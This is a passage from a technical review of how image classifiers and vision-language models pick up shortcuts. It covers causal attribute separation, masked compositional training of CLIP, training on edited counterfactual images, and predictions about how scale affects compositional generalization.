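One test used computer-drawn shapes and left half of the 24 combinations of colour and shape out of training. Accuracy on the missing combinations was 47% for the model with this separation and 26% for a similar model without it. Accuracy on the familiar combinations fell slightly, from 86% to 84%. Adding the penalty to an ordinary pair of classifiers had a similar effect, raising accuracy on the missing combinations from 19% to 38%.

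The results on photographs of shoes were more mixed. The causal model recognised 26.6% of unfamiliar combinations, the most of any method, but only 39.7% of familiar ones, while several other methods exceeded 50%. When the choices were limited to unfamiliar combinations, the best method scored 60.9% and the causal model 55.4%. Atzmon and colleagues describe the lower accuracy on familiar combinations as a known trade-off in models trained to be robust to interventions. A model that ignores correlations between attributes and objects loses information that helps with familiar combinations.

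In this work, "causal" refers to how objects and attributes produce an image, not to what should determine a decision. Training requires separate labels for the object and the attribute, so people must decide beforehand what the parts are. The parts aren't always separable, either, because the meaning of an attribute can depend on the object. Atzmon and colleagues give the example that a small bear is larger than a large bird.

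Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models and introduced Attribute Invariant Networks, which reduce the number of extra parameters needed for this kind of separation. These networks improved accuracy on unseen combinations by 23.43% over the baselines while adding 16% to the number of parameters, whereas fully separating the attributes adds 600%. The extra parameters are therefore a weaker objection to built-in structure than they used to be, though these models are image classifiers, not VLMs.

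For VLMs, changing the training task is easier than changing the architecture. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) hid the attributes and relations in a caption and trained CLIP to reconstruct them from the picture, and also did the reverse. They used about 110,000 captioned photographs from COCO. The table compares the resulting model with unmodified CLIP and CLIP after ordinary training on the same photographs.

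| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Ordinary further training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50.0% | 58.7% | 64.3% | 73.1% |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0% | 62.7% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| ARO, word order | 20.0% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 76.0% |
| What's-up, spatial relations | 41.7% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 43.2% |

The model may have made its large gain on word order without using the picture, since a scrambled caption can be recognised from its grammar alone and the method mostly trains the text encoder. Accuracy on spatial relations, which do require the picture, stayed close to chance.

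Another proposal is causal attention, a term that also refers to attention limited to earlier tokens. The proposed method uses a formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data, based on an intermediate variable through which the cause acts. The formula is valid only if that variable carries the whole effect and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Treating a network layer as the intermediate variable doesn't ensure that these conditions hold, so the model still needs testing on edited images.

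### Training on edited pairs

Another approach is to include interventions in the training data. For each of the 1,000 images in the wet-road example, developers can make a copy that adds or removes the pedestrian, leaves the road unchanged and updates the correct action. The combined set then has 500 images each of a pedestrian on a wet road, a pedestrian on a dry road, an empty wet road and an empty dry road, so braking whenever the road is wet is right only half the time. If developers edit only 100 of the images, the same shortcut is still right about 87% of the time.

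Editing can also introduce a new shortcut. In 95% of the edited copies, the correct action is to brake if the road is dry and not to brake if it is wet, because the edit reverses the usual pattern. A network that detects traces of editing could brake for wet roads in the originals and dry roads in the copies, and get 95% of the combined set right without using the pedestrian. Running the original images through the same editor without changing their content, as *Counterfactual Tests* did for a control, would remove this cue.

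Chalupka and colleagues tested a version of this idea on small black-and-white images of bars. Their network made edits that it predicted would switch the behaviour on or off, and the researchers checked the real effect of each edit and added the result to the training data. Almost 40% of the edits failed at the start, compared with about 6% after 20 rounds, when the network had learned to change the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one. The researchers could check every edit because they had written the rule that determined the behaviour. With photographs, someone has to decide what the correct action would be after each edit.

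Developers have used the same approach on captions for longer, adding false captions that differ from the true one by a word or two. Li and colleagues cite evidence that this can make a model oversensitive, so that it also rejects rewordings that mean the same thing. Training pairs should therefore include edits that don't change the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model on missing and mismatched images, since it then declined to answer some questions whose images were fine.

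Oh and Lee's driving models learned to write counterfactual questions about accidents. Their training added counterfactual text but left the videos unchanged, so hazards and irrelevant objects were as correlated as before. Their results are therefore not evidence against this method.

### Predictions for larger models

Scale alone could plausibly weaken shortcuts, provided the training data contains enough exceptions to them. A model that predicts the correct action only from whether the road is wet has an average uncertainty of 0.29 bits, which it can remove by learning to use the pedestrian. Early in training, other improvements lower the loss more. Once a large model has made those, images where wetness and pedestrians disagree account for more of the remaining loss, so it should eventually learn to handle them. If the two agreed in 99.9% of images, however, using the pedestrian would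 remove only 0.01 bits of uncertainty, and if they always agreed, it would remove none, whatever the model's size.

The competing explanations lead to different predictions.

| What limits the models | Accuracy on new combinations | Selectivity between relevant and irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data or capacity | Rises steadily with size | Rises with size, more slowly for closely correlated cues |
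| Too little variety | Rises where training covers more combinations, and little otherwise | Rises only for cues that the new data separate |
| Too few interventions | May rise with size | Stays low where a hidden cause links the cue to the label |
| Lack of built-in structure | Levels off in standard models, while specialised models of the same size do better | May not change, since separating features doesn't select among them |

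For new combinations, the evidence mostly favours more varied training data over simply more of it. Gandhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy fell, often nearly to chance, as captions became more complex, regardless of the model's architecture or the size of its training set. In Gurung and colleagues' small CLIP-style models, larger batches and networks barely improved binding, while better-designed data made it nearly perfect.

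Newer generative models are nevertheless much better than CLIP at matching captions, as GPT-4.1's results on Winoground show. The improvement can't all be attributed to size, because these models also differ from CLIP in their training task, their data and how they produce an answer. The trend also isn't uniform. On CounterCount's altered animals and objects, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, scored below open models of about 30 billion parameters. A larger model may have better vision, which helps it count the legs of a five-legged dog, but also a stronger prior that dogs have four.

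Far fewer studies have measured selectivity. Oh and Lee found values near zero, but their largest model had only 7 billion parameters. A better test would make two edits to each image, one to the relevant feature and one to a correlated cue, and use the edited images to test several sizes of one model family trained on the same data. Adding a second family trained on more varied data would separate the effect of model size from that of data variety.
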